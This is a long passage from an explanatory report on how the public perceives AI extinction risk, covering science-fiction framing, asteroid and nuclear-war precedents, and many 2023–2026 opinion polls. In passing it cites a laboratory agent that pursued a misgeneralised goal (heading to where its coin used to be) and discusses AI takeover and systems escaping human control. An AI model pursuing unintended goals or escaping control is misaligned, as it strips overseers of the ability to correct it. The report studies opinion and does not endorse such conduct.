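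Neither the label nor the reminder of films made a significant difference overall. People who had seen very many science fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the questions about films came first. But these people also differ from others in other ways, and in *The SkyNet factor*, Carpenter had earlier used a survey with the same design and found that having seen the films made no difference. It would be unwise to rely on the result for enthusiasts until someone replicates it. Carpenter also found that support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots".

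These results count equally against the fear that one silly-sounding phrase will make people stop listening and the hope that it will frighten them into agreeing. But autonomous weapons are an easier case than superintelligence, because armies already have nearly autonomous ones and people can object to a machine that decides whom to kill without accepting any forecast.

There is little reason to think that the science fiction genre alone makes people pay less attention. In an early experiment, readers of a story set in a science fiction world understood it less well than readers of a version set in the present. But when Gavaler and Johnson (2020) compared versions that differed by a single word, the gap in comprehension disappeared, and the science fiction readers put more effort into working out what the imagined world was like. Still, someone who has chosen to read a story may behave differently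 from someone who hears a warning and thinks it sounds like science fiction.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether calling AI risk "science fiction" makes people dismiss it. In a simple experiment, researchers could give two groups the same argument, tell one group that critics call it science fiction, and ask both how likely they think the outcome is. For now, the belief that the label has this effect rests on interviews and on what campaigners remember of their own conversations.

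### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

Astronomers who warned about asteroids met the same problem. The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, on what he called the giggle factor: "People would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'"

The astronomer Clark Chapman took part in many of the events that changed this. His *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) recounts that a Harvard astronomer had written about the danger in 1941. In the late 1960s, an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what to do about an asteroid on a collision course with the Earth, but nothing came of it. Several novelists used the idea in the 1970s, and Hollywood made a bad film about it in 1979. Fiction had therefore dealt with the subject for years before officials took any interest.

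Evidence began to arrive in 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their collaborators argued that an asteroid about six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. The following year, NASA brought scientists and military experts together at Snowmass, Colorado, where Chapman was in the group that worked out how large the danger was compared with other natural hazards. In July 1994, astronomers watched pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, each causing an explosion about the size of the Earth. Europhysics News (2001) names the dinosaur theory and the Jupiter collision as the two things that made the danger seem real.

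The films *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* followed in 1998. Writing that October, Chapman thought they were beginning to force more serious consideration of the impact hazard. Europhysics News suggested that they had made the idea familiar to a much wider public, but that viewers might have taken them as science fiction. Both could be right, since a film can give officials a reason to discuss a danger even if its audience treats the danger as fiction.

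The giggle factor took years to fade. NASA promised Congress in 1995 that it would identify all potentially dangerous objects within ten years, but then spent only $2 million a year on the search. According to *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* (Los Angeles Times, 2000), NASA was years behind schedule by the time a British task force reported on the problem in September 2000, and American astronomers were still complaining about the giggle factor. The task force wanted a telescope dedicated to finding threatening asteroids and comets, and the British prime minister was considering the proposal. By 2013 Yeomans was talking about the giggle factor in the past tense.

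The astronomers had advantages that people worried about AI do not. They could watch a collision happen to Jupiter, and they could count craters to calculate the odds, which Chapman put at about one in a thousand per century for an object more than a kilometre wide. They also faced no industry that profited from increasing the danger. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, and experts' estimates of the odds differ by more than a factor of a hundred. The nearest equivalents to the Jupiter collision are laboratory results, such as the agent that kept going to where its coin used to be, and it takes a good deal of argument to get from those results to human extinction. A skeptic could fairly say that astronomers overcame the giggle factor by producing evidence, and that advocates of AI safety should expect to do the same.

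### Nuclear war and *The Day After*

H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 showed that such weapons were possible, so American television's most famous film about nuclear war didn't have to persuade viewers that the danger was real.

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million people. Its makers wanted to show what would happen to ordinary Americans in a nuclear war, not to presidents in bunkers, and no hero rescues them. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) recounts that both sides of the argument about nuclear weapons expected the film to change minds. Supporters of a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties. Opponents warned that the film would overwhelm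 the public.

To measure the film's effect, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) reports a telephone survey of parents the following night, which found that the film had not been very upsetting overall. Overpeck concludes that the film had little impact on public opinion about a nuclear freeze.

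The film may not have had much room to change minds, because so many Americans already agreed with it. By 1982, polls had put support for a nuclear freeze as high as eight in ten, and in a poll from late 1981 three quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years.

Overpeck finds that the film did move many Americans to take part in the debate. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They presented their findings as a correction to the impression that opinion polls had left. Trippenbach and colleagues think the film succeeded in raising salience. That is compatible with the flat polls, because people can come to care more about a danger without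 changing their minds about what to do.

President Reagan, who saw the film before the public did, is an example. He wrote in his diary, quoted by Mental Floss, that it had left him "greatly depressed". He also concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After* is a poor guide to what a film about AI could achieve. In 1983, schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of people could remember cities burning in the Second World War. A film about AI would have to convince its audience that the danger exists as well as make them care about it, and there is no evidence that *The Day After* convinced anyone that a danger existed.

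### Should advocates mention the Terminator?

The campaign against autonomous weapons had to decide whether to use fictional imagery. Carpenter's later study, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), draws on interviews with the campaign's leaders and her observation of its events.

When worried scientists first asked disarmament groups for help, the groups turned them down. As Carpenter explains in *The SkyNet factor*, the groups feared people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears. They didn't launch a campaign until 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm. This is the clearest evidence of science fiction doing harm, but the people it deterred were professionals worried about how they would look. In Carpenter's surveys, the public didn't care what the weapons were called.

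Once they had decided to act, the groups named themselves the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, thought science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentioned it, and that it was better to bring it up and then move on to the real world. The campaign adopted a friendly robot as its mascot and explained in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator. It used the language of military law with governments. At the United Nations meeting in 2014, the speakers who brought up science fiction were defenders of the weapons, who wanted to portray their critics as victims of hype.

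That experience gives advocates of AI safety a reason to avoid film imagery, since opponents can use it against them. Some also remember finding the argument convincing but the conclusion silly, and they don't want to put anyone else in that position. Astronomers had a similar worry about seeming alarmist. In March 1998, some of them announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, then had to withdraw the warning a day later. Chapman thought this undercut public confidence in astronomers' calculations.

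Advocates also have reasons to use fiction. The Royal Society suggests that researchers can start with a film their audience already knows and then explain what is implausible about it. Some participants in its workshops also thought that fear of nuclear disaster had been partly useful, because it led people working on nuclear power to take safety seriously.

Others write new stories, such as *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. It attracted a lot of press attention, but Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that it engaged the wider public, because people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so its pace seems unrealistic. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has held contests for stories set in a plausible and pleasant 2045. Vicsek and Pinter welcome such efforts because the students they interviewed had few good futures to draw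 on.

Advocates probably can't keep films out of the conversation by not mentioning them. Most of the students in Budapest raised science fiction themselves, and so did Ruth's colleague. Garlasco's approach seems more practical than avoidance, although nobody has compared the two. Ruth could say that the film is right about people being unable to switch the AI off, but that she isn't worried about the robots.

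## What do people say when pollsters ask whether AI could end humanity?

Ruth's colleague joked about *The Terminator*, but if a pollster asked her whether AI could threaten human survival, she would probably say she was concerned, as most Americans do. The share who seem to take the idea seriously depends heavily on the question, ranging from 16 to 73 percent in polls from 2025 and 2026.

### The polls side by side

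Three of the polls below came out in September 2026, soon after a researcher quit Anthropic and publicly accused it of gambling with people's lives. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of a poll that Public First, a London firm, ran for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a milder possibility, that AI will harm people.

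The other three polls are older. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed Americans in October 2025, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports their answers about AI. The magazine The Argument ran the poll of voters that Jain wrote about. Respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) picked the most likely cause of human extinction from a list.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question in substance | Result |
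|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Politico, via The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
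| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026; Americans | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 US adults | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, via Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
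| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025; 1,128 adult citizens | Which of these are most likely to cause human extinction? Pick up to three. | 16% picked robots or AI |

Ruth's brother Dan could answer all of these questions honestly, without changing his opinion, and seem worried in some answers but not in others. He gives AI about a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation, so he would tell Quinnipiac that he was somewhat concerned, and he might tell Politico that the risk was moderate. Both answers would put him with the majority. He would tell Yahoo/YouGov and The Argument that AI was unlikely to destroy humanity, and he would pick nuclear war and a pandemic from YouGov's list.

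### Why the figures differ

It makes sense that more people say they are concerned about AI ending humanity than say it is likely, because people can be concerned about things they don't expect. They insure their houses against fire, for example, without thinking a fire is likely. Quinnipiac's question was also about systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival, and anyone who gives the danger any chance at all can agree that it could potentially happen.

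Pollsters also have to decide which answers to add together. From Politico's one question, a journalist could truthfully report that 17, 37 or 63 percent of Americans see a serious risk, depending on which answers count as serious. The Express Tribune rounded the largest figure up to "about two-thirds". Quinnipiac's 73 percent falls to 38 without the people who were only somewhat concerned. The middle answers have no fixed meaning, since one person might call a 2 percent chance of extinction "moderate" and another might save the word for 30 percent. "Almost certain" is also ambiguous, since some of the 17 percent may be almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, and others only that it could. At the other end of the scale, 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

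The gap between Yahoo/YouGov's 53 percent and The Argument's 27 percent is harder to explain, because both pollsters asked about likelihood. The news probably isn't the reason, since the lower figure is the later one and the alarms of September 2026 came after both. The sample probably isn't the reason either. The Argument polled registered voters and Yahoo/YouGov polled all adults, but in Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63 percent of adults and 66 percent of registered voters said yes to the same question about dangerous AI. Yahoo/YouGov's margin of error is about 3 points, far too small to explain the gap.

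That leaves the wording of the questions. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", and a person who expects AI to take over all work and all decisions might say it had destroyed humanity even if nobody died. "Somewhat likely" is also an easy answer to give. These are the best candidate explanations, but nobody seems to have compared the two questions on the same sample.

#### Asking about AI alone

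In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent said very or somewhat. This doesn't show a distinctive fear of AI, because a question about a single danger doesn't require people to compare it with others. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

YouGov's August 2025 poll did require a comparison, because respondents could pick up to three causes from a list. AI came fifth, behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). The three-choice limit alone doesn't explain AI's rank, because many people who didn't pick AI had a choice left. The percentages for all the causes add up to 208, and 10 percent of respondents answered "don't know", so the rest picked an average of about 2.3 causes.

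The list names AI, so it is still an easier test than asking people to name causes unprompted. The answers also contain some noise. Three percent picked a zombie apocalypse and 2 percent an alien invasion, so gaps of two or three points between causes mean very little.

More recently, YouGov asked the same kind of question about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. That is fewer than the 46 percent who were concerned about AI in 2023, even though anyone worried about AI ending humanity should also worry about a technology doing so. The polls are about three years apart, so the comparison is loose, but it resembles the result with Linda the bank teller, where adding a detail made a claim seem more likely. Here the added detail is AI, which gives people something definite to worry about.

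Asking people to compare AI with other causes can even reverse the differences between political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Yet when people picked from a list of causes in August 2025, Republicans chose AI slightly more often than Democrats did, 18 percent to 12. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, but climate change is probably part of the reason too. Fifty-six percent of Democrats picked it and only 12 percent of Republicans did, so Republicans had more picks left for other causes.

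#### Dates, conditions and culprits

The extinction questions in the table don't give a time frame. A respondent who says that AI will probably destroy humanity might mean within ten years or, like many of the students in Budapest, in a century or more. Demand Progress did give a time frame, asking whether AI could be used in dangerous ways "in the next few years". But its question was also easier to agree with, because it asked about danger rather than extinction and gave examples such as biological weapons and blackmail, so its 63 percent doesn't measure how many people expect a catastrophe soon.

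Some questions include a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to do humanity serious harm "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who fully expects proper safeguards can agree with that without being worried. The Future of Life Institute and Demand Progress both campaign on the issue, which is a reason to read their questions closely, though it doesn't make the answers false.

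People also disagree about who would do the harm. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. So many of the 73 percent who worry about human survival may be thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot rather than loss of control. But CBS News found that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Both results can be true because a person can worry about both threats and still worry more about human misuse.

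#### The tendency to agree

Some people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. The results of *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, fit this pattern. Its three agree-or-disagree statements about keeping AI under control drew between 82 and 86 percent agreement. Its eight other questions about government oversight, which asked people to choose between two policies or to support or oppose one, drew between 59 and 78 percent.

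This isn't a clean test, because the statements were also harder to object to. One was that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, which few people would oppose. Another was that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Eighty-four percent agreed, but there is no way to tell how many were agreeing that the risk is serious.

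The same survey contains a better experiment on a different subject. Voters could choose a ban on local data centres (the buildings that house AI computers) or an alternative. When the alternative was data centres with no rules for AI, 57 percent chose the ban. When it was data centres with safety rules, 38 percent did. Changing the alternative moved support for the same ban by 19 points, which is useful to remember when comparing polls about extinction that differ in several ways at once.

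Polls disagree even on whether older or younger people worry more about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. But YouGov found that 21 percent of adults under 30 named AI as a cause of extinction, compared with 11 percent of those over 65. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to weigh concern against excitement, and older voters reported much less excitement, which could explain some of the reversal. Differences between the online panels could explain more of it.

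### The believers who don't rank it

Wording explains why the figures differ, but not whether people who say that AI will probably cause extinction really believe it. People usually act on what they believe, or at least treat it as important, so it helps that The Argument's poll covered both extinction and people's top issues. In that poll, 27 percent called extinction likely and 6 percent put AI in their top two issues. Jain reports that 25 percent called extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. The sizes of the remaining groups can be found by subtraction.

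| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 percent of people who called extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Both figures are rough because of rounding, and the true gap could be somewhat larger or zero. Still, people who expect AI to wipe out humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly had not called extinction likely, and were presumably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

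A similar puzzle is that people are more likely to rate AI a high risk to society than to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, the same month as the Yahoo/YouGov poll. On a five-point scale, 48.6 percent gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society, 34.7 percent for risk to the average American, and 24.1 percent for risk to themselves.

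Only 24 percent of Americans saw a high risk to themselves, although 53 percent told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Anything that destroyed humanity in their lifetimes would kill them too, so many of the 53 percent were either thinking of a distant future or not picturing the event at all. The psychological distance discussed earlier could explain either.

In Eom and colleagues' survey, 41.5 percent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that AI systems such as ChatGPT "can only do what humans tell them to do". A person can believe that about today's systems and still expect later ones to escape control, as 63 percent of the Yahoo/YouGov sample did. But the finding is another sign that many people who expect to lose control of AI have no specific idea of how that would happen.

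#### Are the answers stable?

If people made up their opinions on the spot, they would often give different answers a few months later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes it possible to check this. It covers a randomly recruited panel of Americans, 1,241 of whom said in both February–March and June–July 2026 whether they expected AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years to be positive or negative.

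The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlation for how often people said they used AI was 0.66. People's expectations about AI were therefore about as steady as their reports of their own AI use, although AI use itself can change in four months. This is good evidence against the idea that Americans form an opinion about AI only when a pollster asks.

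However, Annenberg didn't ask about extinction. Someone with a settled dislike of AI could use that feeling to answer a question about the end of humanity in a few seconds, without having considered it before. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* gives some support to this ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe). It found that people with lower neuroticism, less loneliness and more familiarity with technology had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. None of those traits has any bearing on whether AI systems will have unsafe goals, so answers about the future of humanity may partly reflect how people feel in general.

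The same study found that most people disagree with the gloomiest views, such as that AI will take over the world, and are more optimistic than news stories suggest. Most of the apparent conflict with the polls comes from differences in the questions. The claim that AI *will* take over the world is a prediction, and Dan would reject it, as would most of the people who told Politico that the risk was moderate. Only 17 percent of Politico's sample chose "almost certain", the answer closest to that prediction. The study conflicts more directly with Yahoo/YouGov's 53 percent, probably again because "somewhat likely" is vague.

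### Worried people who keep using AI

SmarterArticles emphasizes that Americans say AI may destroy them but still use it for everyday tasks such as drafting emails. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

Two large groups in a poll may not consist of the same people, but their sizes can show the minimum overlap. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 48 percent of voters used AI at least monthly and 63 percent were extremely or very worried about it. Those figures add up to 111 percent, so at least 11 percent of voters must have been in both groups. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent said that products using AI made them nervous and 63 percent expected to use AI tools more. The overlap in that poll is at least 26 percent, and probably much larger.

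Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 2026, half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48 percent of those who used it every day. In the Annenberg survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54 percent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Regular users are somewhat more optimistic about AI, but using it doesn't seem to make the worry go away.

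This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. If Ruth stopped using a chatbot to write appointment reminders, she would have to write them herself, and no company would cancel a training run. People who worry about climate change drive to work for the same reason. Ruth is afraid of a far more capable system that doesn't exist yet, not the chatbot she uses now. Using it would count against her sincerity only if giving it up would reduce the danger, or if she thought this chatbot was about to do something terrible.

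### People who expect the world to end anyway

Some respondents may call extinction by AI likely because they already expect the world to end and AI seems a plausible cause. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on such beliefs by psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. In their main study, of 1,409 American adults, nearly one in three believed the world would end within their lifetime.

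That figure is close to the 27 percent who told The Argument that AI would probably cause extinction, but nobody has shown that they are the same people. It is also not a reliable estimate for the whole country, because Billet's team deliberately recruited a religiously varied sample that included Catholics, evangelical and mainline Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The nonreligious participants thought the end was further away than the religious ones did, so the figure depends on the share of each group in the sample.

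Earlier studies had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet's team suspected that two people who both said yes might mean very different things, and measured five aspects of the belief:

- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the person feels they have over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

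Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. One kind was technological and included unregulated AI, while the others were economic, environmental, geopolitical and societal. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

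People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme measures, though one might expect them to give up. People who thought humans would cause the end also took the risks more seriously, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support measures to prevent it. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one would expect, but they were also more supportive of extreme action, which puzzled the researchers.

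Only about 280 people would have read about technological risks, and the patterns Petrova reports cover global risks in general, so they may not hold for AI in particular. The study is also a survey of beliefs at one time, so it can't show that apocalyptic beliefs cause anything. It still weakens a popular explanation of the polls, that expecting the end of the world simply makes people fatalistic, because the people who expected it soonest were not the least interested in doing something about it.

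It also gives pollsters a reason to ask what kind of ending people have in mind. An evangelical who expects Christ to return and an engineer who expects a misaligned AI might both tell Yahoo/YouGov that AI is "somewhat likely" to destroy humanity. In YouGov's list of causes, 12 percent picked a religious apocalypse, only four points fewer than picked AI.

### What the answers could mean

There are three plausible ways to interpret the gap between what people say about extinction and what they treat as important. More than one can be true, and each probably fits different people.

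On the least flattering reading, the answers are shallow. People have a real, mostly wary feeling about AI, and when a pollster asks about extinction, they pick whichever answer seems to fit that feeling. This explains why 53 percent can answer "likely" in one poll and 27 percent in another, why half of those who see a high risk to society see no high risk to themselves, and why calling extinction likely has so little connection with how people rank AI as an issue. The steadiness of the Annenberg answers is consistent with this reading, because the general feeling was what stayed steady.

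Others, like Ruth, who can picture a housing policy but not an AI policy, may believe what they say but see nothing they can do about it. Such people should support action when someone proposes it, and many Americans do. Eighty-six percent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favoured a pause and 31 percent favoured carrying on. A sense of powerlessness would also fit with people's distrust of those in charge. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 68 percent of the Annenberg sample thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

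If 86 percent want AI safety standards and 27 percent think extinction likely, most of the support must come from people who don't expect extinction and have plenty of other reasons to want standards. So the popularity of regulation doesn't show that a frightened minority is looking for a way to act. Billet's finding that people who think the end of the world is near favour drastic action is better evidence, but it isn't specifically about AI.

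On the most sympathetic reading, people are ranking their problems sensibly. In the same Yahoo/YouGov survey in which 53 percent said that AI would probably destroy humanity, 71 percent were concerned about being able to afford groceries and 60 percent felt more anxious about money than a year before. When a survey asks for only the top two issues, an immediate problem such as a rent increase can easily be one of them. Other effects of AI also seem closer than extinction. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. "Other priorities" was the most common reason people gave Rethink Priorities for rejecting the statement on extinction.

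Jain offers a similar explanation. Voters see worrying possibilities, but the danger stays theoretical until they can see it in their own lives. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Voters seem to expect something similar with AI, since 74 percent told the AI Policy Institute that it will become a more important political issue.

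Sensible ranking is a good explanation for people like Dan, who is concerned about a small chance of something terrible and has bills to pay. It probably also fits a large part of Quinnipiac's 73 percent. It fits the 27 percent who call extinction likely less well, unless they think it is a long way off or that nothing can prevent it. If they were carefully weighing a likely extinction against the price of groceries, they should also put AI in their top two more often than people who don't expect extinction, but they do so only slightly more often. Shallow answers or a feeling of powerlessness seem to explain this group better, and there is more evidence for shallow answers.

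A pollster could separate the three by asking the same people what percentage they would give, by what year, whether anything could lower it, and what they would give up to lower it. The pollster could then ask again a month later. Ruth would say 60 percent both times, within her daughter's lifetime, and would still have no idea what anyone could do. Dan would say 1 percent and ask what the plan would cost. Somebody whose answer was shallow might say 50 percent the first time and 10 percent the second.

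## How has public opinion moved?

Changing a few words can halve the share of Americans who say that AI will probably end humanity, so comparing a 2023 poll with a different poll from 2026 can't show whether opinion changed. Both polls need to ask the same question, and preferably come from the same pollster. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, includes three surveys from June and July 2023 that asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Agreement was 55 percent in YouGov's survey, 59 percent in Rethink Priorities', and 70 percent in the AI Policy Institute's. The 15-point difference between the lowest and highest results, which came seven weeks apart, isn't evidence of a trend.

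Comparable long-run data on public opinion about AI is rare, according to Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems. Most existing poll series start around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the latest results are from September 2026. None of them measures reactions to the Riemann proof that got Ruth interested.

### Worry about extinction fell and then recovered

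The best series of polls on extinction comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Change since previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| November 2023 | 43% | −3 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | −7 |
| March 2025 | 37% | +1 |
| June 2025 | 43% | +6 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | +2 |

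The starting figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which surveyed 20,810 people. The later polls were much smaller. YouGov's November 2023 poll surveyed 1,989 people, and most of the others surveyed about 1,100. YouGov noted at the time that the 36 percent was lower than in April 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the dates and size of that poll. The rise to 43 percent is from YouGov (2025), and the 45 percent is from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

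A poll of 1,100 people has a margin of error of about 4 points, so two such polls have to differ by 5 or 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The ten-point fall by late 2024 and the nine-point recovery by April 2026 are both well beyond that, but the last rise of 2 points could easily be chance. Americans were about as concerned after three years of rapid progress in AI as they had been at the start.

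Some of the people who stopped worrying became unconcerned rather than unsure. The share who were "not at all concerned" rose from 17 percent in April 2023 to 23 percent that November. It was still 22 percent in March 2025, then fell to 16 percent in April 2026. The share who answered "not sure" was 13 percent in the first poll and 14 percent in March 2025, then rose to 18 percent in 2026.

#### Explaining the dip

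The April 2023 figure doesn't seem to have been inflated by the survey's context, even though the same survey asked about a six-month pause in AI development after showing people an argument for one. The context clearly affected support for a pause, which dropped from 69 to 58 percent when YouGov ran a follow-up about a week later with some of the questions changed, according to AI Impacts. Concern about extinction stayed at 46 percent.

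Concern reached its lowest point at the end of 2024, when 59 percent of people used AI tools at least occasionally, up from 51 percent in March. Getting used to AI may have calmed people, but those more familiar with it were more worried, which counts against this explanation. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent overall. These comparisons don't show how a person's concern changes when they start using AI, and some of the difference may come from respondents who hurry through surveys and say yes to everything.

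The remaining explanation is that the alarm of early 2023 wore off. ChatGPT was then a few months old, and a widely reported open letter had just called for a pause. By late 2024 people had heard the warnings and nothing terrible had happened. This explanation fits the timing, and people often worry less when what they were warned about doesn't happen, but no one surveyed people about why they had stopped worrying.

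#### Explaining the recovery

YouGov's other questions help explain why concern rose again in 2025. The table shows the share of respondents who were *very* concerned about each possible effect of AI.

| Possible effect of AI | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| More dependence on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
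| Less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% |
| The end of the human race | 14% | 16% | 18% |

Between March and June 2025, worries about deepfakes, dependence, creativity and face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points, and total concern about extinction rose by 6. All five then levelled off. A plausible explanation is that Americans came to like AI less and gave gloomier answers to every question about it. That seems more likely than that they separately found new reasons to worry about friendship, creativity and human extinction in the same spring.

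The order of events suggests that dislike of AI came first and then influenced people's answers about extinction. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025, while YouGov found little change in concern about extinction. That concern did not rise until June, when the share expecting negative effects had reached 47 percent. This is weak evidence because it is only one such sequence.

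### Dislike of AI grew more than fear of extinction

Over the longer period from 2023 to 2026, fear of extinction and general dislike moved apart. YouGov asked several questions in both years.

| What Americans said | April or June 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 45% |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | 35% | 46% |
| AI's effects on society will be positive | 29% | 31% |
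| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 54% | 64% |
| AI is already more intelligent than people, or is likely to become so | 63% | 54% |

The share who expected harm to society grew by 11 points, while concern about extinction did not change. The share of optimists changed little. It was 26 percent in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a January poll, and 31 percent in April. The new pessimists seem to have been neutral or unsure before, since the share who expected neither good nor bad effects fell from 25 to 17 percent.

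More surprisingly, fewer people now expect AI to become more intelligent than humans, even though its measured abilities grew enormously over the same period. Respondents in April 2026 also foresaw little further progress. Thirty-four percent thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and only 37 percent thought it would be better in ten years' time. These answers are hard to reconcile with a considered fear of superintelligence. Many people don't seem to have noticed three years of progress or don't expect it to continue, which may explain why concern about extinction didn't rise.

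Americans increasingly expect AI to take jobs, but workers' fear for their own jobs has barely changed. In five polls between July 2023 and April 2026, 34 to 36 percent of workers were concerned that AI would cost them their job, hours or pay. YouGov's late-2024 poll put the figure at 28 percent, but it appears to have asked about losing a job separately from losing hours or pay.

#### What other pollsters found

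From 2023 to 2026, general dislike of AI grew while fear of extinction did not, but two earlier Monmouth University polls found the opposite. Between 2015 and January 2023, the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44 to 55 percent, while the share who thought AI would do more harm than good went from 42 to 41 percent.

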